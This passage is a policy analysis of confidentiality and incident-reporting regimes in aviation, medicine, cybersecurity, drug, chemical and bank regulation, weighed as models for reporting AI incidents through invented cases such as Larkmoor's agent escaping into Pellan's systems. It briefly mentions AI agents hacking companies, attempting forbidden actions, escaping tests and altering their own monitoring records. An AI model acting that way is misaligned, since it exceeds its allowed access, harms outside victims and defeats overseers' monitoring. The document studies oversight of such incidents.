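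An FAA regulation bars the agency from using a report made to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from radar or a controller, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The date stamp on the slip NASA returns proves that the pilot met the deadline.

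The programme excludes accidents and crimes. If a report describes an accident, meaning an event with a death, a serious injury or substantial aircraft damage, NASA forwards it to accident investigators and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. It sends reports of crimes, also with the name attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These figures show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how often mistakes happen. Many pilots file in case they later need the waiver, and a hundred reports about one runway could mean that it is badly marked or just that the pilots who use it are conscientious about reporting.

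### Data that airlines volunteer

Since 1996 a separate federal law has protected safety information that airlines voluntarily give the FAA. The FAA may not disclose the information if it finds that disclosure would discourage airlines from providing it, that the information helps the agency's safety work, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The FAA makes these findings for a whole programme at a time.

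One programme collects routine recordings of speed, altitude and engine settings from airliners. The FAA may not use them to punish the airline or its crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. MITRE, a non-profit, pools data from dozens of airlines. Each airline can compare its own figures with the combined ones without seeing any individual competitor's.

Courts do not always protect confidential safety reports. In 2006, a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. A federal judge later refused to treat pilots' confidential safety reports to the airline as privileged. A Florida judge had protected similar reports in 1997, after a crash in Colombia.

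An airline can also avoid a fine by reporting its own violation before the FAA discovers it, stopping it immediately and fixing the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 jets. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying some of the jets for several more days. Two of his inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Any similar relief for AI developers should depend on proof that the developer has stopped the dangerous activity, and someone other than its usual contact at the agency should check that proof.

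### Why patient records stay outside the privilege

American hospitals fear lawsuits more than fines, and a frank analysis of a surgical error would be strong evidence for the patient's lawyer. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send its analysis to a patient safety organization, usually a private body that compares incidents from many hospitals and advises them. The federal health department lists approved organizations but doesn't normally read the reports.

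The law protects "patient safety work product", which includes the reports, interviews and root-cause analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization. Patients' lawyers can't demand this material, regulators can't normally subpoena it, and public-records laws don't cover it. In a criminal case, a judge may release it after reading it privately, if it contains evidence of a crime and that evidence is material and not reasonably available elsewhere.

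The patient's chart, the bill and other original records never become privileged, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. Congress wanted to protect new analysis without taking away evidence that patients and regulators could already get. Without this exclusion, a hospital could hide a damaging chart by attaching it to a report. AI developers would be tempted to do the same with agent logs, so the exclusion is the most useful part of the medical model for AI.

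Courts still have to decide which documents count as analysis. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court ruled that Walgreens could withhold medication-error reports from the state agency that licenses pharmacists, because the company had created them for its patient safety organization. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court refused to protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. A similar law for AI should follow the Florida ruling, or a developer could withhold a report that SB 53 requires by calling it safety analysis.

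The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of these found it valuable, though their opinions are weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be. The same office estimated in 2012 that hospital staff reported only 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because they didn't regard the event as reportable, a problem confidentiality can't fix. In 2025 it found that hospitals still failed to capture about half of such events.

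### Three laws for infrastructure

Power companies, banks and transport operators can use three federal laws. The table shows the main limits, as set out in the U.S. Code.

| | Critical Infrastructure Information Act (2002) | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company files | Security information it volunteers to the Department of Homeland Security | Technical signs of an attack, and defences against it | Reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments, sent to CISA |
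| Public-records requests | Exempt under federal and state law | Exempt under federal and state law | Exempt under federal and state law |
| Lawsuits | Nobody may use a good-faith filing directly in a civil case without the filer's consent | Nobody can sue a company merely for sharing | Courts may not admit the report or drafts made only for it, and nobody can sue over the filing itself |
| Regulators | May use it only for the act's protective purposes | May not use it to regulate lawful activity, but may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules | May not regulate the filer with facts they learned solely from the report, unless they accept such reports in place of their own |
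| Criminal cases | Officials may use it | Officials may use it for listed crimes, including hacking and trade-secret theft | Officials may use it for listed crimes and any crime arising from the incident |

The 2002 act created a category called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. A presidential commission set up in 1996 had found infrastructure owners reluctant to share confidential business information with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. For a document to qualify, the filer must mark it with a statement that the filer expects protection under the act. An official who knowingly leaks protected information faces the same penalties as under the Trade Secrets Act.

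The protection is strong, but it applies only to some filings. The U.S. Code protects only information submitted to the Department of Homeland Security, so a report sent to NIST doesn't qualify. Nor does information that an agency has used its powers to demand, or anything a company submits during regulatory proceedings. A voluntary filing doesn't satisfy any other duty to report, and officials can still obtain the same facts elsewhere and use them freely.

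Filing doesn't make the company's own copy secret. California's Santa Clara County sent its digital maps to the department and then cited the 2002 act to refuse a public-records request for them. A state appeals court held in 2009 that the act restricts disclosure by those who receive the information from the federal government, not by the body that submitted it. Companies were also slow to use the programme. Congress's audit office found in 2006 that the department had received only a few hundred submissions in more than three years.

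### The 2015 act and its December deadline

The 2015 act was designed for speed. Under its main programme, companies' computers send threat data directly to the government's, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains. The act calls the technical signs of an attack "cyber threat indicators". That term would probably cover the commands an agent used to break into a server, but probably not a model's score on a hacking test.

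To get the act's protection from lawsuits, a company generally has to share indicators through the Department of Homeland Security, with exceptions for follow-up messages and reports to its own regulator. The President may designate a second agency to receive them, but the U.S. Code does not allow this to be the Defense Department or any part of it, including the National Security Agency. A developer that sends the commands only to the National Security Agency's AI security centre, as the October 2026 voluntary practices invite it to, might therefore not be protected. The act also doesn't require a company to warn anyone, so one that receives an indicator can legally keep it to itself.

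Companies' use of the programme has been uneven. The department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped taking part.

As of 4 December 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire on 11 December. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). In February, Congress renewed it until the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that such short renewals make it hard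 for companies to plan long term.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that clause. But the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Another stopgap funding bill could include a short renewal. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing funding into late March. If the act were extended to the same date, it would cover the invented Larkmoor incident of 1 March 2027 but might lapse before Larkmoor finished investigating. Information that companies share while the act is in force stays protected after it expires.

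### The 2022 act and its unfinished rule

The 2022 act is the best starting point for a law on AI incident reports. It keeps the report, and documents a company created solely to prepare it, out of court. The underlying evidence, such as logs and emails from before the incident, remains available to plaintiffs and regulators. If a company fails to file a required report, CISA can request the information and then issue a subpoena. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors, so a company that doesn't report loses much of the protection that reporting would have given it.

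The mandatory duties are not yet in force. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that it estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These organisations would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final contents and start date were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected it to take effect in early 2027.

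Under the proposal, large companies in 16 sectors, including transport and information technology, would have to report incidents. If the final rule is similar and in force by March 2027, Pellan might have to report the break-in at its booking system, depending on its size and whether the breach counted as substantial. It is less clear whether Larkmoor would have to report, because the act mainly concerns the organisation that suffers an incident.

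The act assumes that the company filing a report is the victim, but an AI developer may be reporting an attack by its own agent. Prosecutors may use a report to pursue a crime arising from the incident. A hacked power company has little reason to worry about this, but a developer whose agent did the hacking would be handing over evidence about its own conduct. The act also requires CISA to remove the reporting victim's name when it warns other companies. Read literally, this wouldn't cover the developer, which isn't the victim, or the company its agent attacked, which didn't file the report.

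CISA must also share reports with the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. Once the rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident will have to send it to CISA within 24 hours. If a developer reports an incident to NIST because NIST isn't an enforcement agency, the report might still reach agencies that are.

### Hiding a source among five developers

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous by removing the name, flight number and date, because several hundred thousand other pilots could have filed it. Suppose only five companies train frontier models. An outsider could then guess the source of an anonymous report correctly one time in five without reading it. If the report describes a hacking test on an unreleased model, and only two companies ran such tests that month, the one that didn't file it can be certain that the other did.

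An agency could delay publication, combine several incidents, or describe only the general lesson. It could also publish a problem only after three developers had reported it, much as statistical agencies withhold figures that cover too few firms. But that rule would hold back the first report of a new danger, which is the warning other developers need most, and a similar rule in aviation would have kept the TWA crew from hearing about United's near-miss.

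An authority should therefore promise to keep the developer's name from the public only if its warning can be general enough not to reveal it. It can more realistically protect the names of employees, the identity of the victim and the details of an unrepaired flaw. The regulator should always know which developer filed the report. NASA can discard a reporting pilot's name because the FAA has other ways of watching pilots, but no agency watches AI development nearly as closely.

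### Separating the report from the enforcer

The European AI Office receives incident reports and also investigates the companies that file them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have been required to report the breach, so another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is better not to report an incident when the requirement is unclear. Supporters of the investigation could reply that a regulator should ask questions when a company provides too little information, which is hard to dispute if OpenAI's report lacked detail.

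NIST's AI centre resembles NASA in that it can't fine anyone. But NASA's independence wouldn't have reassured pilots without the FAA's formal promise not to use the reports for enforcement. No equivalent promise binds the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or state attorneys general when a developer writes to NIST. The centre also has to keep developers' goodwill, since it tests their models by agreement. A closer copy of the aviation system would give the reports to a body with no role in testing or promoting AI, and Congress would have to bar enforcers by law from using them.

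Pilots value the waiver because they can lose the right to work. In the Medicare case, a 10-day reporting deadline would have given OpenAI until 22 August, counting from when its security team documented the breach. But OpenAI had no duty to report, so the waiver would have had no penalty to cancel. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

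Ten days would also be too long where a shorter legal deadline applies, such as New York's 72 hours. Illinois will have the same limit from the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta. Relief from a penalty should depend on meeting the legal deadline. Voluntary reports should have a separate limit of perhaps 10 days.

NASA's model suits individual employees better than companies. An engineer who left a safeguard off by mistake is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a chart. But her employer can dismiss her, and the state can't prevent that as easily as it can waive a fine. A version for AI would have to prohibit employers from retaliating and override non-disclosure agreements. It would also need to remove far more than her name from the report, since perhaps only a dozen people worked on the test.

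### What an injured outsider needs to know

Most aviation reports describe events in which nobody was hurt, so NASA can usually keep the reporter anonymous without depriving a victim of anything. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim needs to know which system it entered, what it copied and how it got in. Developers haven't always provided this information quickly. Google waited nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Fischer and Presta.

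The medical exclusion for original records solves this problem only if the victim can get the records. Patients have a legal right to see their own charts, but Pellan has no similar right to the log of Larkmoor's agent, which may be the only complete account of what happened on Pellan's servers. A law that borrowed the medical privilege would therefore have to give victims prompt access, without a lawsuit, to the parts of the log that concern them. Larkmoor could still keep its root-cause analysis private, and Oakline could do the same with its test questions.

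Other potential victims also need a warning, though usually a less detailed one. The 2002 act handles this fairly well because it lets the government issue warnings while protecting the source and any proprietary information, but it doesn't require the government to issue them. For AI incidents, the agency that receives the report should be required to tell the owners of similar systems about a serious flaw within a fixed number of days, unless it records a reason for waiting.

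### Proposals for AI incidents and near-misses

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed the most detailed exchange. Its ten authors included researchers at Google DeepMind. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive evaluation results, descriptions of incidents and near-misses, and information on safeguards. Governments would also receive information about how developers train and use their models. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own.

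Reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but a developer could contribute trivial reports and read everyone else's serious ones. Reciprocity also offers nothing to a hospital or shipping company that has no frontier model to report on. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that information about safeguards overlaps with information about capabilities. Methods for making a model behave as intended can make it more useful as well as safer, so sharing them with other developers may give away a commercial advantage.

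Competing companies would also need protection from antitrust law. The 2015 act protects competitors when they share threat indicators and help each other with cybersecurity, but it probably wouldn't cover sharing information about deceptive behaviour or dangerous biological knowledge. If Congress let the act expire, an exchange that relied on it would lose even the protection for new cyber warnings.

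Others have proposed collecting reports from more sources. Kris Shrishak, a technology researcher, argued in 2023 for an AI near-miss reporting system modelled on aviation's. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports.

The main difficulty is defining a near-miss. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a set distance apart, so they can tell when two have come too close. There is no agreed equivalent for AI agents. An agent under test may try hundreds of forbidden actions in an afternoon, and if each one counted, a single evaluation could produce hundreds of reports. If only events that could plausibly have led to catastrophe counted, developers would again have to investigate before they knew whether to report.

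Observable failures would be easier to recognise. A developer could report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the test, alters its own monitoring record or gets access that its operator didn't intend, and whenever staff find that an important safeguard was off. A thousand attempts by the same route could go into one report. If the agent entered someone else's system or caused damage, the event would count as an accident, and the developer would have to name itself and notify the victim. CISA's updated reporting form is a useful precedent because it adopts a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques, so that officials can connect incidents that companies might otherwise describe differently.

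Under such a rule, the invented Larkmoor case would have been reportable a week earlier, when the engineer noticed the faulty connection. A near-miss report that day could have prompted other laboratories to check their networks, and someone at Larkmoor who read it might have postponed the test on 1 March. But the engineer evidently didn't think the fault was urgent, so a system that relied on her judgement might never have received the report.

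## What drug, chemical and bank regulation offers

Companies routinely send drug, chemical and bank regulators test data and internal records, even when nothing has gone wrong. What stays secret differs by industry. American drug law lets a supplier hide its methods from its own customer. Chemical law makes companies justify many of their secrecy claims, most of which lapse after ten years. Bank law keeps examiners' findings secret indefinitely and forbids even the bank to reveal them.

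### The drug master file

A pill manufacturer often buys the active ingredient from a supplier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know how the supplier makes it, but the supplier may not want to tell its customer, who could then make the ingredient itself or take the recipe to a cheaper supplier. So the supplier can send the recipe directly to the FDA in a drug master file. Packaging makers can do the same, according to FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*.

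The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets another company's application rely on the file only if the supplier authorises this in writing. The supplier signs a letter of authorization (LOA), adds it to the master file and gives the customer a copy for its application. Even a company that relies on its own master file needs a letter. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026) gives the policy as "No LOA = No Review" in a summary by an FDA supervisor.

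The FDA neither approves nor rejects a master file, and normally reads one only when an application relies on it. If the FDA finds a problem, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the applicant only that the file is deficient. The supplier must list everyone it has authorised and what information each may rely on, and notify them when it changes the file.

Johnson's slides include an example of a letter that was too broad. A master file covers two factories, but the applicant buys only from the first. Because the letter authorises the whole file, the FDA assumes the applicant uses both. It has never inspected the second factory, so it rejects the application. The supplier can fix this with a new letter that names only the first factory.

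### An invented master file for hospital software

Suppose an invented firm, Selwick, sells software that reads hospital records and warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. It runs on Larkmoor's main model. Selwick needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and the FDA wants to know about the model, but Larkmoor won't show Selwick how it trained it. An FDA procedure for handling master files already covers medical devices as well as drugs, so the two companies might not need a new law. They could proceed like this:

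1. Larkmoor files a master file on version 4.2 of its model. It lists the sources of training data, the medical evaluations with all their failed runs, the known weaknesses and the safeguards.
2. Larkmoor signs a letter that names Selwick, the sepsis product and version 4.2. If the file also covers version 4.3 and the letter doesn't specify a version, the FDA may assume that Selwick uses both.
3. Selwick applies with its own evidence, which covers the alarms, the screens that nurses see and a test on 40,000 patient records. In that test, the software caught 91 per cent of sepsis cases.
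4. The FDA reads the two files together and sends any questions about the model to Larkmoor.
5. When Larkmoor plans to change the model, it amends the file and tells Selwick, which tests its software again.

The fourth step could catch an error that neither company would find alone, because only the FDA knows both which records Selwick used and what data Larkmoor's model was trained on. Selwick took its 40,000 records from a public research collection, and Larkmoor's file lists that collection among the model's training data. The model may have memorised some of the answers, so the 91 per cent figure could be much too high.

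The FDA could also use the list of authorised companies after an incident. If someone found that version 4.2 misread a common blood test, the agency could look up every product whose maker had permission to rely on that version. At present, a regulator would probably have to ask the developer which hospital suppliers use its model.

But regulators couldn't rely on a master file to learn about a dangerous model. Filing is voluntary, and the FDA would have no reason to open Larkmoor's file until a customer applied. It would then read the file to assess a sepsis product. A master file could therefore support the approval of particular products, but not replace incident reports or the EU's model reports.

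The FDA's rule for biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, is also a precedent against using master files for something as complex as an AI model. The agency generally doesn't let makers of these products rely on someone else's master file for the drug substance, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* makes an exception for certain older products that the agency originally approved as ordinary drugs. The FDA expects these makers to know and control how their products are made, because small changes in the process can alter a product in ways that later tests miss.

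A large AI model resembles a vaccine more than a simple chemical in this respect. Retraining can change its behaviour in situations nobody thought to test, and Selwick, which is responsible for the alarms, wouldn't know what to check. The FDA could reasonably accept Larkmoor's master file only if Larkmoor also gave Selwick a plain summary of the model's known failures, the uses Larkmoor hasn't tested and each change it makes to the model. Selwick would then know what it is selling, and Larkmoor's training methods would stay protected.

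### Clinical reports that Europe publishes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes much of the evidence that a drug works. Since October 2016 it has put companies' clinical reports online, including the study protocols and statistical methods, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. It aims to publish them within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on the drug, and the policy also covers applications that failed or that the company withdrew. Companies must remove details that could identify patients. They may also propose redacting commercial secrets, but they must justify each redaction, and EMA generally doesn't consider clinical data commercially confidential.

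Outside readers can find things that regulators and journals missed. By 2014, governments had spent billions stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu. That year Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, analysed the drug using full clinical study reports instead of journal articles. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

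Publication takes a lot of staff time because EMA has to check every company's proposed redactions. It published 54 dossiers in the first year. In December 2022 it suspended the programme for everything except COVID-19 medicines, then resumed it for new active substances that received its scientific opinion from September 2023 onward. *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* (Quigley, 2024) set out a plan to add most other new applications from the second quarter of 2025, but not those for generics.

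Two drug companies argued that the EU's general presumption of confidentiality for some kinds of file should cover all such reports in full. PTC Therapeutics objected when EMA decided to release a clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, surprised many observers by siding with the companies, but the Court rejected their argument (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*).

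The Court held that an agency may use a presumption of confidentiality but doesn't have to, and that EMA was free to examine the reports passage by passage, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). Before the agency decides, a company that wants a passage kept secret must identify it and explain how someone could misuse it. The Court found MSD's and PTC's witness statements irrelevant because EMA didn't have them when it made its decisions.

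cep's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (2020) objected that the Court had recognised the risk of misuse but still created a disproportionate "duty of disclosure". Rivals can learn from a clinical report, but the companies had the chance to identify the specific passages that would help a competitor, and a company that can't identify any probably has little to keep secret.

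The rulings mean that the AI Office could treat a whole model report as confidential, but a developer couldn't force it to. A developer that files 200 pages with a blanket claim is in PTC's position. It should prepare its explanations when it files, while the people who ran the tests still work there.

Clinical reports are an imperfect model for AI evidence because publishing an AI test can make it unreliable. Reading a drug trial's protocol doesn't affect whether the drug works in the next trial, but if Larkmoor published Oakline's tasks, the next model could learn the answers. The AI Office could copy EMA by publishing a test's purpose, number of attempts, grading method and full results, but it would have to withhold the questions for as long as anyone uses them.

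### Chemical companies' secrecy claims

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act governs the secrets that American chemical companies give to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress rewrote it in 2016. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company must claim confidentiality when it files, and can't wait until someone asks for the document. It has to state that it:

- has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret;
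- has determined that no other federal law requires its disclosure;
- has reason to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm;
- has reason to believe that nobody could readily discover it through reverse engineering.

A company official must certify that the statement is true. The third item resembles the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court dropped from FOIA three years later in *Argus Leader*, but the requirement still applies to chemicals. The fourth would make it hard for some AI developers to claim secrecy for the hidden instructions they give a chatbot, because users often get the chatbot to repeat them.

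Most claims also need substantiation, though the law exempts some categories, including manufacturing processes, customers' names and sales information. EPA must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. For the second group, EPA reviews every fourth submission that contains such claims. If EPA misses its 90-day review deadline, the claim stays in force.

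This system replaced one in which companies could claim that almost anything was confidential. *Decades of Out of Control CBI*, from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reports that claims for new chemicals rose sharply after 1982, when EPA stopped asking for reasons at the time of filing, and that EPA never reviewed the vast majority of them. Congress's audit office reported in 2005 that about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained some information the company had marked confidential.

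Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA received 25,027 cases that were subject to review, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It reached a final decision in 10,693:

| Decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all claims | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied all claims | 3,042 | 28% |

EPA closed another 6,814 cases without a decision, mostly because the claims turned out to be exempt from review. That leaves 7,520 still under review. EPA's page lists 17,364, which is probably a mistake, because it doesn't fit the page's other totals and EPA had counted 7,121 six months earlier.

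EPA rejected at least part of the claims in about two of every five cases it decided. This suggests that many companies claim too much even when they have to give reasons. But the totals don't separate weak reasons from missing paperwork, and the cases aren't a random sample of all claims. EPA was much more lenient at first. By June 2019 it had approved 523 cases in full, approved 34 in part and denied only five, according to National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. EDF complained that EPA's published explanations of its early decisions were so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell what kind of information EPA had agreed to hide.

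Reviewing a quarter of submissions still puts some pressure on companies to justify their claims. If a company makes unjustified claims in five submissions, there is about a 76 per cent chance that EPA will review at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76). An AI regulator might receive a few dozen model reports a year, so it could review the claims in all of them.

### Secrets that expire

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), most confidentiality claims that need substantiation expire after ten years. EPA must notify the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To extend the claim, the company must submit a request at least 30 days before expiry and justify the claim again. If it misses that deadline, EPA may publish the information without further notice. A claim can be extended any number of times, provided EPA agrees each time. The first claims under the 2016 amendments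 began to expire in June 2026, and EPA has been sending notices and posting lists of expiring claims, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reported that EPA expected expiry to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

Expiry helps with the problem, raised by the Medicare case, that nobody gains much by reopening an old file. Under section 14, information loses its protection unless the company acts to keep it secret. But the ten-year term is far too long for most AI evidence. A claim that Larkmoor made in March 2027 would last until March 2037, when its model would be obsolete. A two-year term would suit training methods and evaluation results better, and a description of a software flaw could lose protection once the owner confirms the repair. Instructions for making a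 pathogen should never become public by default, because they don't become safer with age.

Section 14 also requires EPA to share protected information with people who need it urgently. In an emergency, a doctor, nurse, firefighter or poison-control worker can get the identity of a secret chemical immediately and sign a confidentiality agreement later if the company wants one. EPA tells the company afterward. A similar rule for AI incidents would let a hospital's security staff get the commands an agent had used against another hospital while an attack was still under way.

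### What a health and safety rule would expose

Companies get much less protection for health and safety studies. Once a chemical is on the market, or the law requires testing or advance notice of it, section 14 no longer prevents EPA from disclosing studies of its effects. If someone requests such a study under FOIA, EPA can't refuse by citing the exemption for confidential business information. The company can still protect details that reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions of chemicals in a mixture.

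A rule for AI safety evaluations that copied this wording would produce very uneven results. Suppose Larkmoor had filed a full evaluation record for its main model, which is on sale:

| Invented evidence | Under a copy of section 14 | A better rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, number of attempts and failed runs | Public | Public |
| Grading method | Public | Public |
| Training methods and mix of training data | Protected, as a process or mixture | Protected for two years |
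| Prompts and tools that got the best score | Disputed, since they are both a test method and a business secret | General description public |
| Oakline's test questions | Probably public, as part of the study | Protected while anyone uses the test |
| Correct instructions for making a pathogen | Probably public | Never public |

Copying the rules in the last two rows would be a serious mistake. A chemical study becomes more useful as more people read it. Workers who learn that a solvent damages the liver can avoid it, and hardly anyone will use the finding to poison people. But a successful answer on a pathogen test becomes more dangerous as more people read it. FOIA doesn't exempt information just because it is dangerous, so a developer would often have to rely on the business exemption, which the copied rule would remove.

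The rule would still be worth copying with those two exceptions, because the first row covers what the public most needs. A developer couldn't hide a bad safety result by calling it a trade secret. The rule would also settle how to treat tests of unreleased models. The chemical rule applies before a chemical is sold if the law already requires a notice, so a legislature could use the internal-use summaries in California and New York as the trigger for an AI rule.

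### Bank examiners and their findings

American regulators examine most banks every 12 to 18 months and have long kept examiners at the largest ones year-round. Examiners can read loan files, board minutes and almost anything else, including trade secrets. They rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 and list the problems it has to fix.

Bank examiners' reports, ratings and related letters are called confidential supervisory information. FOIA's Exemption 8 covers them as a class, so regulators can withhold them without showing that release would do harm. A federal appeals court held in *Gregory v. FDIC* (1980) that the exemption applies even after a bank has closed. A court can still order disclosure in a lawsuit. A separate privilege protects the examiners' opinions, but not facts, and the court can override it if the litigant's need is strong enough.

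Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the information belongs to the Federal Reserve, and the bank must keep it secret too. The bank may show it to its directors and staff, and on certain conditions to its outside lawyers and auditors. It generally needs permission to show it to anyone else, so it can't tell investors its rating, even an excellent one.

This last rule, which applies even to banks with good ratings, is meant to prevent bank runs. If those banks could publish their ratings, depositors would assume that any bank that stayed silent had a bad one, and might withdraw their money from a bank that could have recovered.

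AI developers don't face runs as banks do. If one developer published a favourable assessment from the AI Office and its competitor refused to publish its own, a hospital choosing between their models would learn something useful, and the competitor would have a reason to improve. A ban on disclosure would also stop Larkmoor from telling Selwick that officials had found a fault in its model. AI law should let developers publish what a regulator tells them, though it could require a developer that publishes part of an assessment to publish all of it.

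### The privilege statute for banks

A company that shows its lawyers' advice to a regulator usually risks losing privilege over it. Congress removed this risk for banks in the Financial Services Regulatory Relief Act of 2006. Under that law, giving a document to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision doesn't waive any privilege against anyone else. For example, a customer who sues the bank still can't demand privileged legal advice that the bank gave its supervisor.

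The law lists the agencies it covers, and the list didn't include the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when it began work in 2011 and asked banks for privileged documents. The bureau argued that banks were protected anyway, and Congress added it to the list in December 2012. An AI statute should therefore protect documents that a developer gives to any authority supervising AI, since the American government has set up new AI offices several times and may well do so again.

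If such a statute covered Cal OES, Larkmoor could show officials its lawyers' memo on the escape without having to give it to Pellan. Pellan would lose little, because it couldn't have got the memo if Larkmoor had shown it to no one, and it could still demand the logs. This protection is probably the easiest part of bank law to transfer. It would most help a regulator that is in regular contact with the developer and would otherwise have to keep asking what the lawyers had removed.

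### Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank that day. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review that included supervisory documents the public would normally never see.

They showed that examiners had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting problems with how it managed risk. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 but hadn't delivered it by the time the bank collapsed. Barr concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and hadn't pushed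 it hard enough to fix the problems they did find.

Secrecy hid the supervisors' failures more than the bank's. The bank's accounts at the end of 2022 disclosed losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Any careful investor could have found that number, but nobody outside could have known that examiners had listed 31 problems and were waiting for the bank to fix them. Congress's audit office also found in 2023 that regulators had been slow to escalate, and it had made similar criticisms after earlier banking crises.

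It isn't clear that publishing the findings would have saved the bank. Publication might have forced the managers to act in 2021, or started the run a year earlier. The review is also limited as evidence because the Federal Reserve was investigating itself. Outsiders can't check the comparison with similar banks because the findings on those banks are still secret.

Federal law does require some openness after a bank fails. If the failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must investigate why, and the regulator can't use Exemption 8 to withhold the report. AI law could easily adopt a similar rule. If a supervised developer caused a serious incident, an inspector outside the supervising office would have to report publicly on what the supervisors had known and done.

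### Speed of change

A chemical is still the same substance ten years after a company files a study of it, and a drug ingredient usually changes only when its maker alters the process. AI developers, however, may replace a model within months. A master file therefore works for AI models only if it describes a fixed version that the developer promises to keep running. In the invented case, Larkmoor would have to pay to keep version 4.2 available until Selwick had tested the next version.

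A law Congress passed in 2022 makes this easier by letting the FDA approve certain changes to a medical device in advance, if the maker specifies what it will change and how it will test the result. Selwick could ask in advance for permission to move to version 4.3 once the software passes an agreed set of tests, instead of filing a new application for the update.

Resident examiners deal better with change because they don't have to wait for a filing. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors still fell behind as the bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and a developer's most capable model can improve faster than the bank grew.

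### Agreed test methods

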